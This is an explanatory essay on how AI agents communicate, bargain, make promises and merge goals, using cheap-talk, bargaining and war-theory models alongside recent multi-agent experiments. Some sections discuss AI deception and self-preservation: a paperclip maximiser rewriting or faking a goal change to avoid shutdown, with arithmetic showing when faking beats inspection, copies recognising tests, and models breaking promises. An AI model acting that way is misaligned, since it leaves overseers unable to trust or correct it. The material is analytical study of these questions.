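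To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A gives a probability of 0.7 to there being ore in the north and that B gives it 0.4. Let $E$ stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. A's probability must then be 0.7 whatever private evidence A has, as long as that evidence is consistent with $E$. Averaging over all these possibilities gives a probability of 0.7 for northern ore given $E$ alone. The same averaging for B gives 0.4. But agents with the same prior must give northern ore the same probability given $E$, so this is a contradiction.

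Two agents can agree on a probability and still miss an answer that their combined evidence would give them. Suppose there is ore under a hill if and only if two soil samples have the same colour, and each sample is equally likely to be red or grey, whatever the colour of the other. A has seen one sample and B the other. Each says that the probability of ore is one half, so they agree and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other the colours, they would have known whether there was ore. Agents with a common goal therefore do better to share their evidence than to compare conclusions.

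Agents with different priors may still disagree after sharing all their evidence. Suppose A's designers gave it a prior of 0.9 that the ore is in the north rather than the south, and B's designers gave it 0.1. Both read the same survey, whose result is three times as likely if the ore is in the north. A's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 0.96. B's rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25.

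Now suppose A and B can build only one factory, which will make 100 paperclips if it is near the ore and none otherwise. A expects about 96 paperclips from a northern factory and 4 from a southern one, while B expects 25 and 75. A would give up as many as 92 paperclips to get the factory built in the north, and B would give up almost 50 to get it built in the south. Each has a reason to sabotage the other's plan, even though they have the same goal and evidence and may fully understand why they disagree.

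A might reconsider if it learned that its designers had picked 0.9 carelessly, since its prior would then be no better grounded than B's. But if A takes its prior for granted, B's opinion helps it predict where B will dig and is no evidence of where the ore is.

### When the goals drift apart

In the restaurant example, Susan had no reason to lie. But if two machines' goals differ slightly, the speaker has a reason to exaggerate, as a buyer or seller does when bargaining. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis.

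Suppose B has surveyed a hill, and A has to decide what share of its steel to send there. The share that would lead to the most paperclips is $t$, which B knows. As far as A knows, $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. B's goal has drifted a little, so that it counts paperclips from its own hill slightly more than others, and it would like A to send $t + b$. Both machines know the bias $b$. If A sends a share $a$, their utilities are

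$$U_A = -(a-t)^2 \qquad\qquad U_B = -(a-t-b)^2$$

so each loses the square of the distance between what A sends and what it would have preferred.

Suppose $b$ is 0.05. If A took exact reports at face value, B would add 0.05 to the truth. A knows this, so it would subtract 0.05. B would then add 0.10, A would subtract 0.10, and they would never reach a point where neither wanted to change. B may still be able to tell A something, because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message can have meaning without being precise. If A responds to B in only a few different ways, the only exaggerations available to B may be too large to be worth making.

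Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into intervals, and B reports only which interval contains $t$. In this example, A then sends the share at the midpoint of that interval. At a boundary $t_i$ between two intervals, B has to be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would misreport values close to the boundary. Its preferred share, $t_i + b$, must therefore be halfway between A's two responses:

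$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}+\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$t_{i+1}-t_i = (t_i-t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $N$ intervals and the lowest has length $\ell$, their lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, B can send $N$ distinguishable messages only if

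$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

When $b$ is 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so B can send at most three. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one below. The boundaries are therefore 2/15 and 7/15.

| B's message | What it tells A about $t$ | Share A sends |
|---|---|---|
| **"Low"** | between 0 and 2/15 (about 0.13) | 0.07 |
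| **"Middle"** | between 2/15 and 7/15 (about 0.47) | 0.30 |
| **"High"** | between 7/15 and 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose $t$ is 0.40, so B would like A to send 0.45. If B truthfully says "middle", A sends 0.30, which is 0.15 too little for B. If B says "high", A sends 0.73, which is 0.28 too much. B therefore tells the truth, although it would have exaggerated by 0.05 if A would have believed it. Because B wants A to send more, A can take a small claim more literally than a large one, so the low interval is the shortest.

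Three vague messages help A a lot. If A heard nothing, it would always send half of its steel, and its average squared error would be 0.083. With the messages, the error falls by about four fifths, to 0.016. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that B's average loss is always A's plus $b^2$, so it is about 0.018. If B could make its exact reports believable, it would lose only $b^2$, or 0.0025. A's distrust therefore hurts B too, and B would give something up to be able to prove what it knows.

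The number of possible messages falls quickly as the bias grows. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), four messages are possible only below a bias of 1/24, three below 1/12 and two below 1/4. B can tell A everything at a bias of zero, but nothing from 1/4 upwards, where only babbling is left. Step (4) of the argument for indifference, that statements never change the best action, is then true of this choice, and A will ignore what B says about the hill. Their goals still overlap considerably, since both want A to send more steel when the hill is richer, but at a bias of 1/4 they cannot act on this through talk alone.

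These limits apply to a single message about a single quantity that can take any value in a range. If $t$ could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, B could report it exactly as long as its bias was no more than 1/8, because even the smallest lie, a shift of 1/4, would overshoot what B wants by at least as much as the truth falls short. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that long conversations can achieve more than a single message can.

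An agent can sometimes make a believable comparison even when its absolute claims aren't believable. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the customer to buy one of them, no matter which. Praising both would be pointless, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In his example, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the customer gains too. Similarly, a machine that always wants A's steel can't convince A that its presses are good, but it may be able to tell A credibly which of its two presses should get the steel.

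### Promises a speaker would make either way

Unlike B's report about the hill, which concerns a settled fact, a promise concerns the speaker's own future choice. Aumann argued in 1990 that this can make a promise worthless even when keeping it would be in the speaker's interest. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his game, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting rabbits and hunting a stag, which takes both of them.

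| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both would do best by hunting the stag together, but hunting it is the better choice for Artemis only if the chance that Calliope joins her is above 7/8. Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt the stag. The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts the stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if Artemis intends to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to go after the stag, which gives Artemis 8 instead of 7. Since Artemis would make the promise whatever she intended, Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

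Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force, but they suspect that talking would make the hunters much more likely to hunt the stag. One reason to agree with them is that if Artemis is confident Calliope will believe her, her best plan is to promise to hunt the stag and then do it. She would break the promise only if she thought there was more than a 1 in 8 chance that Calliope would hunt rabbits anyway. So to decide whether to believe the promise, Calliope has to judge how confident Artemis is that it will work.

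Experiments with people give some support to both sides. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, found that promises worked very well when the speaker made them before choosing what to do, but much less well when the listener knew the speaker had already chosen. The second case is close to the situation in Aumann's argument. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000) also reports that talk moved people towards the better outcome, but such agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless.

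A common goal removes the difficulty. Suppose both hunters care only about the total catch, which is 18 if both hunt the stag, 14 if both hunt rabbits and 8 if they split up. If Artemis intends to hunt rabbits, she now wants Calliope to know it, because misleading her would reduce the total from 14 to 8. Artemis's promise to hunt the stag is therefore self-signaling, and Calliope can believe it.

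Even a little concern for the other hunter is enough to remove the incentive to mislead her. If Artemis gives Calliope's catch a weight $w$, then when Artemis hunts rabbits she gets 8 from misleading Calliope and $7 + 7w$ from having her hunt rabbits too. Misleading her is therefore worse for Artemis whenever $w$ is above 1/7. A needed a much larger weight, 1/2, before it would share the ore deposit whatever B did. So two machines with partly conflicting goals may be able to trust each other's promises in some games and still fight in others.

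Talk helps less in the prisoner's dilemma. In the exchange of nickel for cobalt, a promise to ship is not self-signaling, because each machine wants the other to ship whether or not it plans to ship its own metal. The promise is not self-committing either, because each machine gains by keeping its metal.

### What a clippy's word is worth

An example from Farrell and Rabin shows when a clippy's word is the "non-weak evidence" that Clippy took it to be. Sally is applying for work with an employer who has a demanding job and an easy one, and who wants to match her to the right job. If she would be bored in the easy job when she is able, and overwhelmed in the demanding job when she isn't, the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whether or not she is able, her answer is no evidence of her ability.

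A clippy asking for steel is like Sally applying for the better-paid job. Its statement that it wants paperclips is good evidence only as long as impostors are rare, can't speak CLIP or haven't realised what they could gain by saying the same. As more impostors learn to make the claim, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Clippy's confidence may have been reasonable when only clippys spoke CLIP, but it would soon stop being reasonable once a staple maximiser learned the language.

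The statement that troubled Clippy is more believable. A machine that says it wants to stop making paperclips can expect its neighbours to repair it or melt it down. An impostor would want to avoid this, and so would a productive clippy that still wants paperclips. A machine that says this therefore probably means it, unless it is malfunctioning or a rival is forging its messages to get it dismantled.

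Clippy itself faced the problem of impostors. When CronoDAS doubted its promise of $50,000, Clippy replied that CronoDAS could ask other people whether a clippy had given $1,000 to an AI research institute. This was a sensible answer, because a listener who can check a claim doesn't have to take the speaker's word for it.

Sobel describes what happens when speakers can prove what they say. Suppose A knows that one of three machines can make 40 paperclips from a load of steel, another 80 and the third 120, but not which is which. Each machine has records it can show but can't forge. If none of them shows its records, A values each at the average, 80. The best machine therefore shows its records. A now values the other two at 60 each, so the machine that makes 80 shows its records too. A can then infer that the last machine makes 40 without seeing its records. When every speaker wants the listener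 to value it as highly as possible, and the listener knows that they could all provide proof, a speaker can't hide a low value by staying silent.

Inspecting another machine's code or weights might allow this kind of proof about goals. If a true paperclip maximiser had nothing else to hide, it would let A look inside, and A would become suspicious of any machine that refused. But an honest machine might also refuse, because the same weights could reveal where it stores its steel or how to break into it, so a refusal wouldn't prove much about its goals.

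In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing well that she has at least a certain level of skill, but she can't prove that she has no more, because she might be deliberately playing below her best. Similarly, a machine that makes paperclips in a test proves that it can make them, but not that it would keep making them once it had all the steel. A would learn more by testing a copy in many situations, unless the copy could recognise the tests.

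Reading a goal directly from the weights would avoid this problem, but researchers can do so only partially. Comparing weights is much easier. If B's weights are identical to A's, A can infer that B would respond as A would to the same inputs, even if A can't interpret the weights. A still has to verify that B is actually running those weights and find out what instructions B has received. Even then, if their goal is agent-relative, A learns only that B is a rival.

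### How current models speak and listen

Researchers once worried mainly that machines would not understand each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) studied AI agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves. The agents did very well with their usual partners but badly with agents from separate training runs, because each run had developed its own code for giving hints. Language models largely do not have this problem, since they all learn from human language. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), simple messages before a game were enough to produce nearly perfect cooperation between language models.

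Current models reveal more as speakers than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the role of B, with biases up to 0.12, and scored their messages from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything). At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82. The models usually added their bias to the truth. When $t$ was 0.40, for example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would report about 0.52, and a listener who had noticed the habit could subtract 0.12 to recover $t$.

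The models showed some strategic ability. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 65% to 80% of its messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% to 99%. Their openness also did not hurt them, because the listener was a statistical procedure that had already learned how each model spoke. Against such a listener, playing the equilibrium at a bias of 0.12 would have caused a model more than three times the loss that its transparent exaggeration did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

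Evidence from other games suggests they would be less open. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the crew. The impostors mostly made evasive and ambiguous statements instead of telling outright lies, though this rarely helped them win. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest.

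Listeners differ in how they respond to broken promises. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* also included agents that promised to cooperate and then defected. Some models usually stopped cooperating once they detected the betrayal. Others kept trying to cooperate however often the defectors exploited them, which made defection considerably more rewarding. Speakers have no reason to keep promises to listeners that never update on broken ones.

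Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that models can fail to use what others know even when they have no conflict of interest. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them named their branch of the shared code "mvp-game-loop". They needed different names, and to choose them they would have had to talk first. In Hi-Lo, thinking alike would have helped, because they would all have chosen the same standard without communicating.

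Talking did help with a task that agents could divide up. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With the Claude Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws, built tools for themselves and learned to specialise. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and were told to search only the core of each project. Within the core, the two methods were about equally efficient, but the agents that talked mostly found different flaws, with only 12 found by both groups.

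Another experiment tested whether agents can share evidence that only one of them has. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew something that the others didn't, and together these private facts showed which option was right. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

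In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the bias in these groups was zero, so each agent could have told the others everything and they could have believed it. But to benefit from this, an agent has to recognise that the fact only it knows is the one that matters, and the others have to give that fact more weight than their existing agreement. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way. The two machines with the soil samples made a similar mistake when they compared conclusions without sharing the colours.

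Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, believing too much. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. Because the scouts' reports partly overlapped, a careful listener could identify the liar once two others had contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a smaller and cheaper line of Claude models, fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed close to 85%.

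Making a model generally more trusting or more suspicious would help with one of these problems and make the other worse. An agent that knows a decisive fact and a scout that is lying can look the same to a listener, since each reports something that nobody else has. The listener has to find out whether other reports contradict the speaker, and whether the speaker would want to be believed even if the claim were false.

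## Trade, threats and merged goals

An AI can benefit from listening to another AI whose goal has nothing in common with its own. In the comments on *How best to show dying is bad*, Perplexed describes a paperclip maximiser (A) that gets 20 tonnes of cobalt a year from a thumbtack maximiser (B) in return for 50 tonnes of nickel. Neither machine values what the other makes.

Suppose a tonne of nickel is worth 1,000 paperclips to A and a tonne of cobalt 4,000. To B, a tonne of nickel is worth 3,000 thumbtacks and a tonne of cobalt 5,000. Each year A trades 50 tonnes of nickel for 20 tonnes of B's cobalt. A gives up nickel worth 50,000 paperclips for cobalt worth 80,000, and B gives up cobalt worth 100,000 thumbtacks for nickel worth 150,000. Both gain, even though both prefer a tonne of cobalt to a tonne of nickel, because cobalt is worth four times as much as nickel to A but less than twice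 as much to B.

A would trade up to 80 tonnes of nickel for 20 tonnes of cobalt, and B would accept anything above about 33. To find an amount in that range, A has to know that B wants nickel and roughly how much, but it doesn't have to decide how many thumbtacks a paperclip is worth.

The payoff table for this trade showed that both machines keep their metal when one last exchange is due. A yearly contract is different, because a machine that cheats loses its partner. Suppose each machine ships until the other fails to, and then never ships again, and let $\delta$ be the chance each year that there will be another year. With the payoffs in that table, shipping every year is at least as good as cheating now if

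$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Perplexed thought that the obsolete machine should arrange a fair transfer of the contract before having itself dismantled. The arithmetic gives it a selfish reason to do so early. If B learned that its partner was about to disappear and that no successor would want cobalt, it would stop shipping at once.

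### How rational machines could end up fighting

A machine that can take what it wants by force has an alternative to trade. Suppose machines A and B both want a deposit of 100 units of ore, and a fight would destroy 40 units and leave the winner with the other 60. If each is equally likely to win, fighting gets each of them an average of 30 units. Even without any goodwill, both would then prefer a split that gives A between 30 and 70 units and B the rest.

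The example adapts one from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), where two sides can divide 100 dollars or pay 20 dollars each to fight over it. Fearon, a political scientist, asked why rational states ever go to war. Because both sides lose something by fighting, there is nearly always a settlement that both would have preferred beforehand. He concluded that rational states could fail to reach such a settlement for only three reasons.

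The first is *private information*, something one party knows about itself that the other cannot observe, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A and B each believe they would win nine times in ten. Each then expects 54 from fighting, and no division of 100 units gives both 54. The overconfidence must be large to rule out a deal. If each put its chances at seven in ten, each would expect 42, and any split that gave A between 42 and 58 would satisfy both.

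As Fearon points out, if two opponents' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than one, they cannot both be right, and rational opponents would know this. They could pool what they knew, agree on an estimate and find a bargain, so a full explanation of why they fight must include what stops them from sharing what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and had used it to build an effective plan of attack. It could hardly have proved this advantage to the Russians without giving away the plan.

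A fight can also break out when neither side is overconfident. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 50% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance. Fighting is worth 30 to a weak B and 48 to a strong one. A can make one final offer, and B accepts if the offer is worth at least as much as fighting.

| | B is weak | B is strong | A's average if B is strong with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
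| **A offers B 48** | A gets 52 | A gets 52 | 52 |
| **A offers B 30** | A gets 70 | they fight, A gets 12 | 58.4 |

A does better on average with the low offer, so it knowingly accepts a one-in-five chance of a fight. A can't learn B's strength by asking, because a weak B would also say "strong", an answer worth 18 units to it. Fearon proves that in this kind of bargaining, a statement B can make without loss or risk doesn't change A's demand, provided that A doesn't choose its demands at random. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian move against Serbia, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would find too harmful to itself or too dangerous, and such actions can start the war they are meant to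 prevent.

### When neither side can bind itself

The second reason applies even to machines that know everything about each other. If whoever attacks first wins nine times in ten, attacking first is worth 54, so each machine would need at least 54 to leave the other alone. These are the same numbers as in the overconfidence case, but here both machines are right about their chances, so better information wouldn't help. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

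They lack *commitment*, the ability to bind their own future actions in a way that others can see and they cannot undo. This also matters when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but next year B will win nine times in ten. A can get 30 by fighting now. Next year, fighting will be worth only 6 to A, and B will offer it little more than that. B would happily promise A half the ore for good, but it would have no reason to keep the promise next year, so A attacks today to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later. Fearon suggests that the rising side may do better to give away part of its new strength. An AI system due for a large upgrade would be in B's position, and its neighbours would have a reason to strike first even if they didn't suspect it of hostility.

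The third reason is that some prizes are indivisible, such as a throne or the last free server. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the winner can usually compensate the loser, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If A and B drew lots for an undamaged deposit, each would get 50 on average, compared with 30 from fighting. But the loser of the draw would get nothing by accepting the result and could still get 30 by fighting, so a lottery prevents a fight only if both can commit to accepting the result.

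### Good trades that fail

Private information can prevent a worthwhile trade even where nobody can use force. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade when the following conditions hold:

- One seller owns a single indivisible object, one buyer may want it, and neither minds risk.
- Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere within some range.
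- The two ranges overlap, so that either side might turn out to value the object more.
- Each side may refuse to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

The seller gains by overstating what the object is worth to it, and the buyer gains by understating. A procedure has to leave each of them enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, but under these conditions the trade doesn't produce enough for both.

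Suppose A is selling a press to B for nickel, and its value to each machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes. They play by a simple rule: both name a price at once, and if B's price is at least as high as A's, they trade at the midpoint. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two values, there is an equilibrium in which the machines name

$$\text{A asks } \tfrac{2}{3}v_A + 25 \qquad\qquad \text{B offers } \tfrac{2}{3}v_B + \tfrac{25}{3}$$

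If the press is worth 40 tonnes to A and 60 to B, A asks about 52, B offers about 48, and the trade fails. If both had told the truth, they would have traded at 50 and gained 10 tonnes each. In this equilibrium they trade only when the press is worth at least 25 tonnes more to B than to A. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure would do better on average. The failed trades are the least valuable ones, so the machines still get 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. An outsider would have to put in at least 16.7 tonnes on average to make sure every worthwhile trade happened, which equals the average gain from making all those trades.

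The conditions matter. Suppose the press is worth either 1 or 4 to A and either 0 or 3 to B, with nothing in between. A fixed price of 2 then brings about every worthwhile trade, and neither side can gain by lying. Having more than one thing to trade can also help. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two sides bargaining over two different assets. If each side owns one, a fully efficient procedure is possible when the assets are complements (worth more together than the sum of their separate values) but impossible when they are substitutes (worth less together than that sum). If one side starts with both assets, the results are reversed. Two machines that each own half of a matching pair of tools are therefore in a better position than two whose tools do the same job, because completing a pair is usually worth more to the buyer than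 a single tool is to the seller.

All these results assume that neither side can prove its value. If A could read B's goal and production plans, it would know what the press was worth to B. This is one reason to think AI systems might bargain in ways people cannot.

### Merging two goals into one

Two machines could also avoid haggling over every press and deposit by bargaining once, over a *merged goal*, a compromise goal that both agree to pursue. It usually takes the form of a weighted sum:

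$$U_M = w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B$$

A theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 explains why. Suppose A, B and the merged machine all maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs, and the merged machine is indifferent between two prospects whenever A and B both are. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision. Unlike a contract for cobalt and nickel, a merged goal also covers situations that neither machine foresaw.

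That leaves the weight. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, where each side's gain is measured from what it would get without an agreement. In the conflict over ore, both machines can get 30 by fighting, so if A's share is $x$ they maximise

$$(x-30)(70-x)$$

and A gets 50. If A would win seven fights in ten, fighting would be worth 42 to A and 18 to B, and the same rule would give A 62. Nash derived his rule from four requirements. No other outcome may be better for both sides, and two sides in identical positions must get the same. Removing options that they would not have chosen must make no difference, and neither must the units in which each side's utility is expressed. The last requirement is useful here, since paperclips and thumbtacks have no common unit.

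Nash's rule gives each side a reason to exaggerate how much fighting is worth to it. If A can convince B that this value is 10 higher than it really is, A's share goes up by 5. So the private information that can cause a fight can also hinder a merger, although the machines would have to overcome this problem only once.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people can, for example by merging their utility functions. He argued that AIs that can merge won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that people could retire comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property.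 Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which might put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

In the discussion under the post, readers objected that an AI's goal might not exist separately, because it could be spread throughout a neural network. Dai answered that AIs might isolate the parts that encode their goals and optimise a weighted average of the outputs. He expected AIs that could do this to outcompete any that couldn't. That is plausible only if having a separable goal doesn't make an AI much less capable in other ways, which nobody has shown. Another objection was that AIs might find it harder than people to enforce agreements, because a program that breaks a deal can copy itself elsewhere, while a person has a body and can't easily hide from the government.

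Another reader wrote that deciding how to divide the benefits is a big obstacle to human cooperation, and that AIs would face it too. Dai considered enforcement the bigger problem. Suppose everyone knows that one country would have a 90% chance of conquering another in a war that would cost each a trillion dollars. They could settle the matter by rolling a ten-sided die and save the money. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it would attack anyway, so the weaker country's chance of being conquered would rise from 90% to 99%. A complete merger would solve this problem because no separate party would be left with a reason to attack.

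The most technical objection was that one goal may be much easier to satisfy than the other, so a merged machine might ignore the harder one. Suppose a tonne of steel makes 1 million paperclips or 2 million thumbtacks. If a paperclip and a thumbtack have equal weight, the merged machine makes only thumbtacks. If a paperclip has a weight of 2/3 and a thumbtack 1/3, every division of the steel is equally good by the merged goal, so the machines also have to agree on a tie-breaker. This makes the weighted sum a clumsy way to share a single resource, though it works better when each further paperclip is worth less than the one before. The reader who raised the objection later accepted that agents with the same beliefs and unlimited reasoning might well find a weighting they could agree on.

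### When the merging machines disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that without them, the weights in an efficient merger can't stay fixed. Each machine judges the plan by its own beliefs, so an efficient plan maximises $w_A$ times what A expects plus $w_B$ times what B expects. If $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities they gave in advance to an observation $o$, then after seeing $o$ the merged machine should weigh their goals in the ratio

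$$w_A\,P_A(o) : w_B\,P_B(o)$$

Suppose the two machines start with equal weights, and A gives rain a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. If it rains, A's goal gets four times the weight of B's, and if it stays dry, B's goal gets four times the weight of A's. Two rainy days with the same forecasts would make the ratio 16 to 1 in A's favor. Over time, almost all the weight goes to the goal of whichever machine predicts better.

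Both machines agree to this because each expects to win the bet. A expects its share of the weight tomorrow to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B expects the same for its own share. The shares always add up to 1, so at least one machine is too optimistic. A machine that loses several bets will want to withdraw, so this kind of merger depends heavily on a binding commitment.

Critch's rule also helps machines that have the same goal but different beliefs. Two machines with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 for northern ore had a reason to sabotage each other's factory, even after both had read the same survey. If they merged under the rule with equal weights, they would start from the average of their priors, 0.5. The survey would raise this to 0.75, so they would build in the north. Each machine would expect to do better if it could dictate the decision, but neither could count on that.

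### Rewriting one's own goal to be trusted

An AI might adopt other agents' wishes without any formal merger, to keep them from destroying it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a paperclip maximiser, about as intelligent as a human, that realises its programmers may switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would probably realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

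The machine judges this change by its effect on paperclips, as it would any other, and being switched off would result in fewer of them, so the change is only an apparent exception to goal preservation. Miller and colleagues say such changes will happen mainly when others' treatment of the AI matters to it and they can at least partly observe its goal.

Some numbers show how much depends on that last condition. Suppose the machine would make 1,000 paperclips if left alone with its present goal, but has only a 20% chance of surviving if it keeps that goal openly. Its expected output is then 200. If it really rewrites its goal and everyone trusts it, it makes 500. It could also fake the change. If inspectors detect a fake with probability $d$ and then destroy the machine, faking is worth

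$$1{,}000\,(1-d)$$

which is more than 500 whenever $d$ is below one half. If inspectors couldn't tell a real change from a fake at all, the machine would gain no extra trust by making the real one. So the claim holds for a machine that others can read fairly well, and fails for one that can deceive them. Greater intelligence could push the result either way, because a more capable machine may be better at faking. In the story, the rewritten machine even searches itself for a hidden mechanism that its former self might have planted to bring back the old goal.

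A machine that can rewrite its goal once can presumably do it again. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that each adopt a half-and-half goal. They then meet a stronger machine that wants thumbtacks made and paperclips destroyed, and it threatens war unless they come to share its goal. They agree because cooperation will produce an enormous number of thumbtacks, which are now half of what they want. The former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting paperclips destroyed, although it approved each change by the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by adding a rule in the first rewrite against any later change that would be worse by its original goal.

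Still, if a machine honestly rewrites its goal to include the other machines' preferences, those preferences become part of what it pursues, where before they mattered only as information. It has to find out what they are before it can include them, and the others will have a reason to overstate what they want.

An agent can also modify itself to gain an advantage in bargaining. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an agent has to agree with a partner on how to split 100 dollars, so it modifies itself to suffer enormously if it gets less than 80. The partner will probably give it the 80. But if the partner has done the same, they can't agree and both get nothing.

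### When it pays not to listen

Game theorists study contests like this with a game called *Chicken*. Suppose A and B send diggers into the same narrow tunnel from opposite ends, and each can yield or keep going.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A holds** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each machine's best choice is the opposite of the other's. If B locks its steering and A finds out, A gets 1 by yielding and 0 by not yielding, so it yields and B gets 5. But if A can't find out, and B knows this, locking the steering doesn't affect what A does. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For instance, a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from a family he can't reach.

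Without commitments, the machines could each choose at random. If B yields with probability $q$, yielding is worth $1 + 2q$ to A and holding is worth $5q$. These are equal when $q$ is 1/3. In equilibrium, each machine yields a third of the time and gets about 1.67 on average. That is more than the 1 that A gets when B can force it to yield, so A benefits from being unable to hear. The benefit disappears if B wrongly believes that A can hear, because B may then lock its steering and A may not yield.

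This is an exception, though a narrow one, to the rule that free information never hurts. As with the two manufacturers, it arises because A's listening changes B's behaviour. A machine that ignored every message would be safe from B's commitments, but it also couldn't arrange to trade cobalt for nickel.

Threats sharpen the conflict between these two aims. Suppose B says that it will melt 500 paperclips unless A hands over steel worth 80. The threat can work only because B knows that A wants paperclips. By openly announcing its goal, Clippy invites trade but also shows an extortionist what to attack.

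B's threat to melt the paperclips is hard to believe, because once A has refused, carrying it out would use energy and produce no thumbtacks, which are all B wants. To make the threat believable, B has to commit in advance to carrying it out, and A has to learn of that commitment. If A has already visibly committed to refusing all such demands, B has nothing to gain by making one.

Each machine therefore has an incentive to commit first. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the *commitment races problem*. Suppose that in the tunnel both machines hurry to lock their steering. With probability $c$ they both do so before either has heard about the other, and they collide. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Racing is then worth $3(1-c)$ on average, while letting the other machine commit is worth 1, so racing is better if $c$ is below 2/3. If $c$ is one half, each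 machine averages 1.5 and half of their encounters end in a collision, although both could have had 3 by yielding.

Kokotajlo worried that capable AIs might make binding commitments very early, before they understood the situation well enough to choose well. They might even avoid thinking about other agents, since learning what another agent has committed to could give that agent power over them. This problem is more serious if machines can easily make commitments that are both visible and irreversible. A machine that can secretly undo its commitment gains nothing by rushing to commit first, because other agents have no reason to believe it.

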